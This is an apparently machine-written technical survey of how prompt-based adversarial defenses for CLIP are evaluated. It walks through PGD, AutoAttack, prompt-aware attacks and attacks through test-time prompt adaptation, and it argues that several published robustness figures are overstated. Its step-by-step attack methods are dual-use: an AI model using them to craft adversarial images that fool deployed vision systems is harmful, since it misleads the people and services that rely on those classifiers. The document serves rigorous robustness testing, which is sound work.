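# Adaptive attacks and overstated robustness in prompt-based CLIP defenses

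## Prompt-based defenses for CLIP and how robustness is measured

CLIP is a neural network that matches images with text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on pairs of images and captions. To classify an image, a user writes down category names, which don't have to be fixed during training, and CLIP picks the one whose description fits the image best.

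CLIP is also easy to fool with adversarial images, which are pictures that an attacker has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model mislabels them. In *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, Fu and Zhang (2026) report that an attack that changes each pixel value by at most one step on the usual 0–255 scale cuts CLIP's accuracy from 87.4% to 1.0% on photographs of pet breeds and from 83.9% to 0.7% on pictures of food.

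The standard defense is adversarial training, which retrains the network on adversarial images, but this takes a lot of compute for a model as large as CLIP. Prompt-based defenses keep the network's weights fixed and adjust a few vectors in its input. Papers on these defenses report large gains in robustness, but a weak attack can make a defense look more robust than it is.

### How CLIP assigns a label

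CLIP has two encoders. The image encoder turns a picture x into a vector f, its embedding. The text encoder turns a description of each class c, by default a phrase such as "a photo of a dog", into a vector g_c of the same length. The model compares f with every g_c by cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) and converts the similarities into probabilities with a softmax:

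$$p_c(x)=\frac{\exp(\cos(f,g_c)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{C}\exp(\cos(f,g_j)/\tau)}$$

The temperature τ controls how sharply the softmax separates the classes. *R-TPT* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives its default value as 0.01. This value comes from CLIP's pre-training, where Radford and colleagues started τ at 0.07, let the model learn it, and capped 1/τ at 100, so τ could not fall below 0.01.

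So small a temperature matters because the cosines lie close together. Take an invented example with three classes and a picture of a dog:

| Class | Cosine | Probability, τ = 0.01 | Probability, τ = 1 | Cosine after an attack | Probability after the attack, τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.27 | 87.6% | 34.1% | 0.24 | 11.7% |
| cat | 0.25 | 11.8% | 33.4% | 0.26 | 86.7% |
| bee | 0.22 | 0.6% | 32.4% | 0.22 | 1.6% |

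Shifts of 0.03 and 0.01 in two cosines turn a confident "dog" into an equally confident "cat".

The temperature also affects the attack. When an attacker raises the usual cross-entropy loss, −log p_y for the correct class y, each wrong class contributes to the gradient in proportion to its probability. At τ = 0.01, about 95% of the wrong-class contribution comes from "cat", the nearest rival; at τ = 1, it is split almost evenly between "cat" and "bee". Some papers, including *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2024), omit τ from the printed softmax for simplicity, so a tester who codes the attack from that formula runs a different attack from the one intended.

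### Where prompts enter, and what tuning them costs

The text encoder receives each description as a sequence of vectors, one per word or word fragment. A hand-written phrase fixes those vectors. A learned prompt replaces the phrase with M vectors that an optimizer may set freely, followed by the vector for the class name:

$$t_c=[v_1,\dots,v_M,\text{class}_c]$$

Li and colleagues mostly use 16 vectors of 512 numbers each. If all classes share them, the defense consists of 8,192 numbers, compared with 63 million parameters in the text encoder alone. They also test a variant with separate vectors for each class. This variant needs more training images and uses about 8.2 million numbers for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

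A text prompt changes the class vectors g_c but not the image encoder f. An adversarial image therefore keeps the same embedding, and the defense can only change which class vector is closest to it. This may explain why Li and colleagues found that prompt tuning did little to make a CLIP model with ordinary weights robust. Their main experiments start from an image encoder that earlier researchers had hardened with TeCoA, an adversarial fine-tuning method, so their defense relies on a training step that takes more compute than the prompt tuning itself.

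Prompts can also be applied to images. The simplest is a fixed pattern φ added to every image, so the encoder receives x + φ. Chen, Lorenz and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Prompting for Adversarial Robustness*, found that a single universal pattern has too little capacity to defend well. Li and colleagues also found that an image pattern helped only slightly. With their largest training sets and a budget of 4/255, it raised average robust accuracy over 11 datasets from 10.3% to 13.1%, while a shared text prompt raised it to 24.8%. Other methods feed learned vectors into the image encoder alongside the image, which does change f.

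Prompt tuning takes less computation than adversarial training because its updates require less work. Adversarial training alternates between attacking a batch of images, which takes K forward and backward passes through the image encoder for a K-step attack, and adjusting all the encoder's weights. Prompt tuning's update needs only one forward pass through both encoders and one backward pass through the text encoder. Li and colleagues still craft new adversarial images at every iteration, because the best attack changes along with the prompt. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, instead attack each training image once, store the resulting embeddings and tune the prompt against them. On the pet-breed data this took at most a tenth of the time adversarial training did, but the method never trains the prompt against attacks aimed at that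 prompt.

APT (Li and colleagues) and AdvPT (Zhang and colleagues) both fix the prompt before deployment. R-TPT and TAPT (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead tune the prompt for each test image, without knowing its label, by comparing the model's predictions on augmented copies of the image. This adds computation to every use. In timings by Sheng and colleagues on UCF101, a dataset of human actions, APT needed 208 seconds of training in total and R-TPT needed 0.58 seconds per image, so R-TPT's total running time exceeds APT's training time after about 360 images.

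### The attack as a search

An attacker looks for the change δ that does the most damage within a limit:

$$\delta^\star=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta,\,t',\,y)$$

Here y is the correct label and L is the loss. The attacker computes L with the prompt t′, which may differ from the defender's prompt t. The norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel value, and the perturbation budget ε caps it.

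The budget ε limits how much the attacker may change each color value in an image. An ordinary digital image stores these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and software rescales them to the range from 0 to 1, so one step is 1/255. With ε = 4/255, a red value of 120 can become anything from 116 to 124. The attacker may change every value at once by up to this amount, and a 224 by 224 pixel image has 150,528 values. Papers do not always state the unit. Sheng and colleagues write ε = 1.0 and ε = 4.0, which make sense only as multiples of 1/255.

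Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual way to search. It starts from random noise within the budget and repeats one update:

$$\delta_{k+1}=\operatorname{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta_k+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_\delta L(x+\delta_k,t',y))\big)$$

The attacker uses the gradient to determine whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases the loss. Each step uses only the gradient's sign, so every value moves by the same amount α. The first clipping moves any value of δ that exceeds the budget back to the limit, and the second keeps x + δ between 0 and 1.

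For evaluation Li and colleagues run 100 steps of size ε/4. At ε = 4/255 each step is therefore one unit on the 0-to-255 scale, eight steps suffice to cross the whole allowed range, and the rest serve to refine the result. (Their printed pseudocode swaps the minimum and maximum in the clipping. Taken literally, it would return a black picture.)

PGD climbs from wherever it starts and can stall. Nothing guarantees that it finds δ*.

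### Why a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

The quantity of interest is the share of test images that keep their correct label under every allowed change:

$$R(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]$$

where ŷ is the label that the defended model assigns and the bracket counts 1 if that label is correct. No one can try every δ. An attack tries some, and the evaluator counts the images that survived. Each success proves that one image is not robust. A failure leaves two explanations open: no harmful change exists within the budget, or one exists and the search missed it. The measured figure can therefore exceed R(ε) but cannot fall below it.

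Two published measurements of CLIP without any defense show how large the excess can be. Both use the same architecture, ViT-B/16, with OpenAI's public weights:

| Dataset | Accuracy under PGD, ε = 4/255, 100 steps (Sheng and colleagues) | Accuracy under PGD, ε = 16/255, 40 steps (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 0.0% | 6.4% |
| Pets | 0.0% | 24.4% |
| DTD (textures) | 0.0% | 11.1% |
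| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 0.0% | 22.2% |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 0.0% | 9.1% |

Any change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 16/255, so true robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget. Apart from small differences in the hand-written prompts, the right-hand column should be zero throughout. The most likely cause is the loss Zhang and colleagues used for PGD, which pushes the image embedding away from its original position without regard to the class descriptions. An embedding can move far and still be closest to the correct class. When they ran AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, against the match between image and text, the same undefended model's accuracy fell to 0.0%.

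The attack used by Sheng and colleagues most probably left the aircraft pictures in their tests effectively unchanged. Undefended CLIP with a ResNet50 image encoder scores 15.7% on both clean and attacked aircraft pictures, although the same attack leaves it at 2.6% or less on the seven other datasets in that table. With ViT-B/16, both aircraft scores are 23.9%, and each defense in the comparison also scores the same on clean and attacked aircraft pictures. Fu and Zhang, by contrast, report 0.0% for undefended CLIP on this dataset at 1/255. The aircraft score accounts for all of the 3.0% average robust accuracy that Sheng and colleagues report for undefended ViT-B/16.

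Using several attacks gives a tighter bound on robust accuracy if the evaluator combines the results image by image. Suppose one attack breaks 60 of 100 correctly labeled images, another breaks 50, and 30 of those images fall to both. Robust accuracy is 40% under the first attack alone and 50% under the second, but only 20 images survive both, so the robust accuracy to report is 20%.

### Gradients that mislead the attacker

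PGD's failure is hardest to notice when the defense corrupts the gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) named this effect in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Obfuscated gradients make iterative attacks fail, but the adversarial images still exist, and an attacker can find them with a different search method. The paper reports that seven of nine defenses presented at one machine-learning conference that year relied on the effect.

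The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) distinguishes three sources of gradient obfuscation. A defense can shatter the gradient with a step that has no useful derivative or is numerically unstable, randomize it by transforming the input differently on each run, or make it vanish or explode by passing the signal through many repeated computations. Test-time prompt tuning could introduce all three. R-TPT, for instance, creates random views of the image, keeps only those on which the model is most certain, and then takes an optimization step. These steps don't prove that the gradient is obfuscated, but an attacker who differentiates through them has to handle each one carefully.

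One way to detect gradient obfuscation is to compare white-box and black-box attacks. A white-box attack uses the model's internals, including its gradients, while a black-box attack relies only on the model's outputs or on adversarial images made with another model. The white-box attacker knows more, so it should do better. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) treats black-box attacks succeeding where white-box attacks fail as a strong indication of obfuscation.

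Evaluators look for other anomalies: a single gradient step that beats a long attack, random noise that produces adversarial images PGD missed, success that does not grow with the budget, or images that are still classified correctly under an unlimited budget. Any of these means the attack's search is not working, but many papers have read too much into their absence. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, studied defenses that inject noise into the network and concluded that these signs do not cover every case of gradient obfuscation, so their absence does not rule it out.

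### What the attacker knows

Robust accuracy also depends on which model the attacker had in view, and published figures differ on this more than their common name suggests.

In a defense-unaware attack, the evaluator crafts adversarial images against the underlying model, without the test-time defense and often with a hand-written prompt, and then tests the defended model on them. Sheng and colleagues evaluate R-TPT this way, arguing that real attackers start from open-source weights and do not know what the victim has added. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows both encoders completely but nothing about the prompt tuning. Such attackers exist, but the resulting figure measures how well adversarial images transfer from one model to another, and it holds only as long as the defense stays secret. To learn the secret in Zhang and colleagues' defense, an attacker would only need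 to steal a small file of 32 learned vectors.

In a prompt-aware attack, the loss uses the learned prompts that the defender deploys, so t′ = t. Li and colleagues evaluate APT this way, after finding that attacks on CLIP were strongest in nearly every pairing they tried when attacker and defender used the same prompt. They regard their evaluation as already adaptive. This argument is sound for a prompt that stays fixed after training, because the attacker has nothing else in the defense to account for. However, using the same prompt does not show how thoroughly the attack searched.

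If the defender tunes the prompt for each image, there is no single t to copy. The prompt becomes a function T of the picture that arrives, perturbation included, and the attacker's problem becomes

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(x+\delta,\;T(x+\delta),\;y\big)$$

A fully adaptive attack solves this version, along with whatever else the defense does at test time, such as averaging over views or deciding whether to intervene. The gradient now has two parts:

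$$\frac{dL}{d\delta}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}+\frac{\partial L}{\partial t}\cdot\frac{\partial T}{\partial x}$$

The first part describes how the perturbation changes the image embedding, and the second describes how it changes the prompt that the defense will choose. A prompt-aware attack that holds the prompt fixed omits the second part, so it cannot steer the adaptation. Including that part makes the attack slow. At 0.58 seconds per adaptation, a 100-step attack on R-TPT would take close to a minute per image, not counting the additional backward passes.

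A fully adaptive attack with poor gradients can do worse than a plain transferred attack, even though extra knowledge can't hurt an attacker in principle, since the attacker can ignore it. A tester should therefore keep the results of the simpler attacks and count an image as robust only if every attack fails on it.

### The order of testing

It helps to start with attacks that take little compute, because a defense that fails early needs no further testing and each result makes the next easier to interpret.

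1. Attack the undefended model at the budget planned for the defense. Ordinary CLIP should fall close to zero. If it does not, the attack is faulty, as the aircraft results suggest, and no later number means anything until the tester has repaired it.
2. Show those same images to the defended model. Low accuracy settles the matter against the defense. High accuracy establishes only that it resists attackers who do not know about it.
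3. Recompute the attack with the learned prompts. A sharp drop reveals that part of the earlier gain came from the mismatch between the attacker's prompt and the defender's.
4. Run AutoAttack on the same model. If accuracy drops again, PGD was using an unsuitable loss or step size, or too few steps.
5. Raise the budget in stages. Accuracy should sink toward zero as the permitted changes become large enough to erase the picture. A curve that levels off well above zero points to a search that has stalled, often on obfuscated gradients.
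6. If the defense adapts at test time, attack through the adaptation: rerun it at every step, average the gradient over its random choices, and substitute a smooth approximation for any step without a usable derivative. This can expose robustness that existed only because earlier attacks treated the prompt as fixed.
7. If the defense first judges whether an image looks attacked and corrects only those that do, include that judgment in the attack's objective. The tester then learns whether an image can fool the classifier and pass as clean at the same time.

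## Attacking with the learned prompts

Tuning the text prompt changes CLIP's class vectors, so an attacker who computes perturbations with a hand-written phrase is targeting vectors that the deployed model no longer uses. A prompt-aware attack uses the deployed vectors in the loss, which requires no extra computation if the prompt stays fixed after training. Only some published evaluations use this attack, and the choice has changed measured accuracy by as little as a fraction of a percentage point and as much as more than 80 points.

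### What changes in the attack

Against a defense that tunes only the text prompt, the attack runs as follows:

1. Load the deployed prompt vectors and join them to each class name in the order the defended model uses.
2. Run the text encoder once per class and store the resulting class vectors g_c.
3. Compute the embedding f of the perturbed image, compare it with the stored vectors and take the cross-entropy loss for the correct class.
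4. Update the perturbation with PGD and return to step 3.

A defense-unaware attack differs only in step 1, where the attacker loads a hand-written phrase. The text encoder runs before the search begins, so both attacks take the same amount of time.

The effect on the search is easiest to see in the gradient. Leaving out the normalization inside the cosine, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image embedding is

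$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f}=\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{c\neq y}p_c\,(g_c-g_y)$$

The attack moves f away from the correct class vector g_y and toward the vectors of rival classes, each weighted by its probability. Backpropagation through the image encoder converts this direction into pixel changes. A different prompt changes the differences g_c − g_y and can also change which rival class is most probable and so gets the most weight.

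Some defenses also feed learned vectors into the image encoder. Step 3 must then include these vectors, because otherwise the attacker computes both f and its gradient on a different network from the defended one.

Comparing the attacker's copy of the model with the deployed model on clean images catches most mistakes here. If their probabilities aren't exactly the same, the attack is targeting a different model.

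### A worked example

Suppose there are two classes and the image has features f = (1, 1). Let w be the correct class's vector minus the other class's vector. The model answers correctly when the margin w·f is positive. The hand-written prompts give w = (1, 0), and the learned prompts give w = (0.6, 0.8). The attack can move the features by a distance of up to 1.5.

| | Features | Margin, hand-written prompts | Margin, learned prompts |
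|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | (1, 1) | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| After the unaware attack | (−0.5, 1) | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| After the aware attack | (0.1, −0.2) | 0.1 | −0.1 |

The unaware attacker moves in the direction opposite (1, 0). This fools the model with hand-written prompts, but each unit of movement lowers the learned margin by only 0.6. The learned margin ends at 0.5, so the evaluator counts the image as robust. The aware attacker moves the same distance in the direction opposite (0.6, 0.8) and causes an error in the model with learned prompts.

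The learned prompts do help in this example, since an attacker needs a distance of 1.4 instead of 1 to cause an error. The unaware attack makes the improvement look much larger because it needs a distance of 1.4/0.6, or about 2.33. At any budget between 1.4 and 2.33, the evaluator reports robustness that the model doesn't have.

A learned prompt can also score well in the unaware test simply by being different from the hand-written one, without being any more robust. For example, learned prompts with w = (0, 1) have a margin of 1, the same as the hand-written prompts, and an aware attacker breaks them just as easily. But an unaware attacker moves against (1, 0), which never changes this margin, however large the budget.

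A real image encoder doesn't let an attacker move the features freely, so only experiments can show how large the effect is in practice.

### Matching and mismatching prompts on CLIP

Li and colleagues measured the effect on CLIP with six prompts: the bare class name, three ordinary phrases, a random string of letters and a random string of digits. They used each prompt for inference and attacked it with all six in turn. Robust accuracy under 100 steps of PGD, averaged over 11 datasets, came out as follows for three of the attacks:

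| Prompt used for inference | Attack with the same prompt | Attack with "a photo of a" | Attack with the letter string |
|---|---|---|---|
| class name only | 9.97% | 10.47% | 12.18% |
| "a photo of a" | 10.40% | 10.40% | 13.61% |
| "an image of a" | 10.42% | 10.47% | 13.40% |
| "this is a photo of a" | 10.61% | 10.55% | 13.81% |
| letter string | 8.53% | 9.72% | 8.53% |
| digit string | 9.40% | 10.16% | 11.07% |

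The matching prompt gave the strongest attack for five of the six prompts. The exception was "this is a photo of a", against which "a photo of a" was stronger by 0.06 points. Switching the attack prompt among the three ordinary phrases changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points, probably because their class vectors are nearly the same. Attacking "this is a photo of a" with the letter string left accuracy 3.3 points higher than the best attack did.

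These gaps may understate the gaps for learned prompts, since none of the six was optimized to resist attacks. The accuracies are also close to the 10.3% that hand-written prompts reach at 4/255 on the hardened TeCoA encoder, which suggests that Li and colleagues used that encoder here. A small perturbation moves the embedding less on a hardened encoder, so a better-aimed attack has less to gain.

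The attack prompt also matters during training. Li and colleagues found that APT worked much better when it attacked with the current learned prompt than when it always attacked with "a photo of a". Perturbing the prompt vectors along with the image brought no further gain.

Li and colleagues also tested APT on adversarial images made with other prompts. If these images did more damage than images aimed at the deployed prompt, that would show that the gradients through the deployed prompt were misleading. They conclude from this and other attacks that APT's advantage does not depend on one particular attack.

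### AdvPT: a defense tested without its prompts

AdvPT dates from 2023, before Li and colleagues published their comparison. In AdvPT, Zhang and colleagues attack every training image with 10 steps of PGD at 8/255. The attack's loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the embeddings of the perturbed and original images, and it uses no text. They store the perturbed images' embeddings in what they call the adversarial embedding bank, then tune 32 prompt vectors until the class vectors match these embeddings to their correct classes.

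Their threat model gives the attacker no "knowledge of prompt tuning", and their main test runs 40 steps of PGD at 16/255 on the image embeddings alone, with the same kind of loss as in training. On Flowers, with the ViT-B/16 image encoder, accuracy under this attack rises from 6.4% with hand-written prompts to 37.4% with learned ones. The results for all eight datasets, each given as hand-written → learned, are:

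| Dataset | Clean images | PGD on image embeddings | RAP, a transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 71.4 → 87.6% | 6.4 → 37.4% | 60.7 → 79.0% |
| Pets | 89.1 → 91.3% | 24.4 → 41.9% | 79.9 → 81.8% |
| Food101 | 86.1 → 84.4% | 14.0 → 38.8% | 68.3 → 68.7% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 62.6 → 70.7% | 14.7 → 35.7% | 55.4 → 60.0% |
| DTD | 44.4 → 67.9% | 11.1 → 39.7% | 33.5 → 50.5% |
| EuroSAT | 47.8 → 68.1% | 22.2 → 55.4% | 19.2 → 40.6% |
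| UCF101 | 66.7 → 77.0% | 9.1 → 27.2% | 56.4 → 66.0% |
| ImageNet | 66.1 → 69.1% | 6.6 → 19.9% | 28.6 → 30.2% |
| Average gain | 10.2 points | 23.4 points | 9.4 points |

The PGD loss contains no prompt, so the attack is the same whichever prompts the model uses. The middle column therefore compares two sets of class vectors on the same images, apart from differences due to any random start, and the attack never adapts to the new vectors.

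In the worked example, this kind of attack only tries to move f far from (1, 1). Moving f to (2.2, 0.1) covers the full distance of 1.5, so the attack succeeds completely by that measure. But the learned margin stays at 1.4, and the hand-written margin rises to 2.2.

The test attack also closely resembles the training attack. Both use the same objective to shift embeddings from the same frozen encoder, and they differ mainly in budget and number of steps. AdvPT's prompts have been fitted to the regions of embedding space where this attack tends to move images. The effect is real, and more training data alone does not produce it. When Zhang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP's image features instead, it scored only 4.1% to 13.8% under PGD on seven of the datasets.

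RAP is a better test of what remains when the attack changes. It builds adversarial images on a separate ResNet-50 network and feeds them to CLIP. Under RAP, the learned prompts gain 9.4 points on average, slightly less than the 10.2 they gain on clean images. The two gains are 1.9 and 2.2 points on Pets, and 9.6 and 10.3 on UCF101. Most of the improvement against RAP could therefore come from the prompts simply classifying better.

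#### Which prompts did the AutoAttack run use?

Zhang and colleagues' AutoAttack run used class vectors in its loss, and AdvPT kept between 3.3% and 29.5% accuracy across two image encoders and eight datasets. This was a prompt-aware evaluation if those vectors were computed from the learned prompts, but if they were computed from the hand-written ones, the result measures transfer from the undefended model.

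The paper does not state whether the attack used hand-written or learned prompts. Its threat model suggests hand-written ones, because an attacker with no knowledge of prompt tuning would have no learned vectors to use. The scores also suggest this, because AdvPT leaves the ordinary, highly vulnerable image encoder unchanged, and an attack aimed at the deployed class vectors should have brought accuracy much closer to zero. Neither is proof, but rerunning the published code and measuring clean accuracy on the exact model given to AutoAttack would settle the question. For Flowers with ViT-B/16, about 71% would mean hand-written prompts and about 88% would mean learned ones.

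AdvPT's accuracy under a prompt-aware attack will remain uncertain until someone tests it, but there is good reason to expect it to be low. AdvPT claims large gains at a perturbation budget of 16/255 with ordinary encoder weights, whereas Li and colleagues' prompt tuning achieved little on such weights even at budgets of 4/255 or less.

### What happens when the attack includes the prompts

The clearest before-and-after measurement comes from outside CLIP. Eskandar, Imtiaz and colleagues (2024), in *ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers*, studied ordinary image classifiers with learned vectors on the image side. They applied two established forms of adversarial training to the prompts, computing the training attacks without the prompts in the network. They then tested the results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes:

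| Training method | Where the learned vectors go | Clean | PGD without the prompts | PGD with the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | input only | 93.21% | 87.62% | 1.15% |
| Standard adversarial training | every layer | 94.84% | 90.30% | 3.04% |
| TRADES | input only | 89.79% | 84.87% | 1.01% |
| TRADES | every layer | 92.64% | 89.65% | 3.17% |

(TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalizes differences between the predictions on clean and perturbed images. The "every layer" versions also retrain the layer that turns image patches into vectors.)

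Eskandar and colleagues describe this as gradient obfuscation, partly because a single gradient step did more damage than ten when the attack left out the prompts. That label is debatable, because ordinary PGD works almost perfectly once the prompts are in the network. The defended model's gradients were therefore usable all along, but the attacker had been computing gradients of the network without its prompts.

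The size of the drop doesn't carry over directly to CLIP, because these prompts change the image features themselves, while a text prompt changes only the class vectors. Leaving them out therefore distorts the attack far more. But these defenses share AdvPT's training error. They were trained on attacks against a frozen network without its prompts, and they looked strong against more attacks of that kind.

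Including the prompts in the training attack improves robustness. ADAPT, the method Eskandar and colleagues propose, does this and reaches 38.27% accuracy under prompt-aware PGD, though its clean accuracy drops to 79.05%. The PGD result still overstates robustness, since AutoAttack lowers accuracy to 19.90%.

For CLIP itself, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning*, include the prompts from the start. Their defense, CAPT, puts learned vectors into the first nine layers of both encoders. It is trained to classify clean images correctly and to keep its predictions on adversarial images close to two references: its own predictions on the clean images and those of a frozen CLIP model. The attack objective contains the full set of learned prompts, P:

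$$\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta,\,t,\,y;\,\theta_I,\theta_T,P)$$

Here θ_I and θ_T are the frozen weights of the image and text encoders. The attack changes only the image and keeps the prompts fixed. Because P includes prompts for both encoders, the attacker uses the deployed image features and class vectors.

Yang and colleagues evaluate with 100 steps of PGD and, like Li and colleagues, start from the hardened TeCoA encoder. With 16 training images per class, accuracy under attack changes as follows:

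| Dataset and budget | Hand-written prompts | APT, shared prompt | CAPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 10.28% | 12.17% | 21.73% |
| Pets, 4/255 | 14.34% | 20.29% | 40.94% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | 38.49% | 40.83% | 38.93% |
| Pets, 1/255 | 58.63% | 65.55% | 61.16% |

On these two datasets, CAPT's advantage over APT is large at 4/255 and disappears at 1/255. With one training image per class, CAPT does worse than the hand-written prompts at 1/255 (41.53% against 58.63% on Pets). A mismatch between attack and inference prompts could explain AdvPT's gains, but it cannot explain CAPT's gains at 4/255. The measured robust accuracies are still upper bounds, and a stronger attack could lower them.

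### Do real attackers know the prompts?

Several research groups defend the unaware test as the realistic one. Sheng and colleagues argue that few organizations can afford to train a model like CLIP, so most choose from a small number of public versions, and an attacker can prepare images against those.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Beyond False Stability*, take the same position. Their method adds strong noise to an image, measures how far the embedding moves, and applies a defense only if it moves more than a threshold. They compute their attacks on the base CLIP model and state that this represents attackers who rely on public models and are "unaware of the deployed defense". They add that three earlier test-time defenses used the same protocol. They also justify the protocol on the grounds that their method uses the noise only to detect attacks and applies the defenses to the original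 image.

The general argument describes a real kind of attacker. Someone who posts adversarial pictures online to disrupt whatever systems process them may know only that many of those systems use CLIP. An unaware attack is the right test for that threat.

The method-specific reason is weaker, because what a defense does with the noise doesn't affect what an attacker knows about the defense. An attacker who learns of the threshold can include the embedding's movement in the attack's loss. An image that stays under the threshold goes to plain CLIP, which keeps only 0.01% accuracy under attack in the same experiments.

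#### How long the secret lasts

Secrecy is also hard to maintain. APT, AdvPT and R-TPT all have public code, and Malik and colleagues say they will release theirs, so anyone can study the method a deployer adopts. R-TPT doesn't even have a prompt file to hide, because it derives its prompt from the test image by a published procedure. An attacker can run the same procedure, though not with the same random choices.

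A defense with a fixed learned prompt can keep the prompt vectors secret, but an attacker who knows the method can train a substitute, which takes only minutes for APT on UCF101. To check whether secrecy would help, a tester can train two prompts from different random starts or different training images, then attack with one and evaluate with the other. If accuracy falls almost as far as in the fully aware attack, secrecy adds little protection.

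An attacker may not need to know the prompts. Eskandar and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained classifiers with prompts in every layer using RayS, which queries the model and uses only the labels it returns. Accuracy fell to 5.06%, close to the 3.04% under prompt-aware PGD. Under a transfer attack, which used adversarial images made on other networks, accuracy was 66.55%. Keeping the prompts secret therefore gave almost no protection against an attacker who could query the model, though it gave some against one who could not. These classifiers aren't CLIP models, but many deployed systems return a label for any image a user submits.

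#### What the unaware test measures

An unaware test measures only transfer, which simple changes to the image can disrupt. Malik and colleagues' attack at 4/255 cut CLIP's average accuracy over eight datasets from 76.1% to 0.01%. Adding random noise of up to 48/255 to every image, with no training or prompt tuning, brought it back to 60.5%. Zhang and colleagues report a similar result on Flowers, where random resizing alone raised CLIP's accuracy under their PGD attack from 6.4% to 60.1%, well above the 37.4% that AdvPT reached by itself.

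A defense that scores 60% in such a test may therefore have only disturbed a carefully fitted pattern of pixels. Noise and resizing can do the same, so they are useful baselines. If a new defense barely beats them, the unaware test provides little evidence that its new part helps.

Running several attacks doesn't solve the problem if they all target the same undefended model. Malik and colleagues tested four attacks, and the average of clean and attacked accuracy varied across them by at most 2.6 points for any one defense. One of the four averages gradients over the randomness in a defense. Plain CLIP has no randomness, so this averaging had no effect if the team followed its stated protocol.

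The measured accuracy is an upper bound even for attackers who know nothing about the defense. They can still guess that the victim has changed something and look for perturbations that work on several prompts, several CLIP versions or noisy copies of the image at once. An evaluation that runs only ordinary PGD on one public model omits these stronger attacks.

### What each test supports

The vectors in the attack's loss determine what a result can support:

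| What the loss contains | If accuracy is low | If accuracy is high |
|---|---|---|
| Image embeddings only | The defense fails even against an attack that ignores the classes. | The model tolerates this kind of shift in the embeddings. |
| Hand-written prompts | The defense fails against attackers who know only the public model. | These images do not transfer well, which helps while attackers know nothing of the defense. |
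| Prompts that the tester trained with the same method | Keeping the deployed vectors secret gives little protection. | Images made for one trained prompt do not transfer well to another. |
| The deployed prompts, in every encoder that uses them | The defense fails against informed attackers. | Robust accuracy is at most this figure, and a prompt mismatch does not explain it. |

On Flowers, AdvPT's learned prompts correctly label 37.4% of the pictures after PGD at 16/255 on the image embeddings, compared with 6.4% for hand-written prompts. The experiment does not support the broader claim that AdvPT has a robust accuracy of 37.4%. On Pets at 4/255, CAPT trained with 16 images per class has a robust accuracy of at most 40.94% against an attacker who has the model and its prompts.

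Reporting both the unaware and the prompt-aware figure is more informative than reporting either alone. A system that scores 60% against unaware attacks and 10% against prompt-aware ones may still resist attackers who have only the public model, but 50 points of its apparent robustness depend on attackers not knowing, guessing or working around its prompts.

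## AutoAttack and larger perturbation budgets

Even when a prompt-aware attack targets the right model, PGD may miss adversarial examples. Its result depends on a step size and a loss that the evaluator picks by hand, and AutoAttack removes most of these choices. Published tests of CLIP defenses also often stop at one small perturbation budget ε. Raising the budget checks whether the attack works, because every defense must fail once ε is large enough.

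Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested AutoAttack on 49 classifiers from recent defense papers. In all but one case it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The standard version has four parts:

| Part | How it searches | Effort per image |
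|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | PGD with an automatic step size | 100 steps |
| APGD with the ratio loss | The same, steering toward one chosen wrong class at a time | 100 steps for each of 9 classes |
| FAB | Looks for the smallest change that alters the label | 100 steps for each of 9 classes |
| Square | Random search using only the model's output scores | 5,000 queries |

### How APGD sets its step size

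Ordinary PGD keeps one step size throughout. Croce and Hein found that its loss usually levels off after a few iterations, so a large number of steps doesn't show that an attack is strong. APGD starts with large steps and shortens them when progress slows. Each iteration computes

$$z_{k+1}=P\big(x_k+\eta_k\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla L(x_k))\big)$$

$$x_{k+1}=P\big(x_k+0.75\,(z_{k+1}-x_k)+0.25\,(x_k-x_{k-1})\big)$$

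where P returns the image to the allowed budget and to valid pixel values. The second line carries over a quarter of the previous move, which steadies the search while the steps are large.

The step size η starts at 2ε, enough to cross the whole allowed range at once. In a 100-step run, APGD reviews its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves η if either condition holds:

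1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last review raised the loss.
2. The last review left η unchanged, and the best loss has not improved since then.

After each halving of the step size, the search resumes from the best image found so far. At ε = 4/255 the step size starts at 8/255, and three halvings bring it to 1/255, the size Li and colleagues used for all 100 steps of their PGD. The evaluator chooses only the number of iterations.

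The rule helps, but the choice of loss function matters more. With cross-entropy, average robust accuracy over 43 models was 54.84% under the PGD variant that most often did best and 54.00% under APGD. Switching APGD to the ratio loss lowered it to 48.53%.

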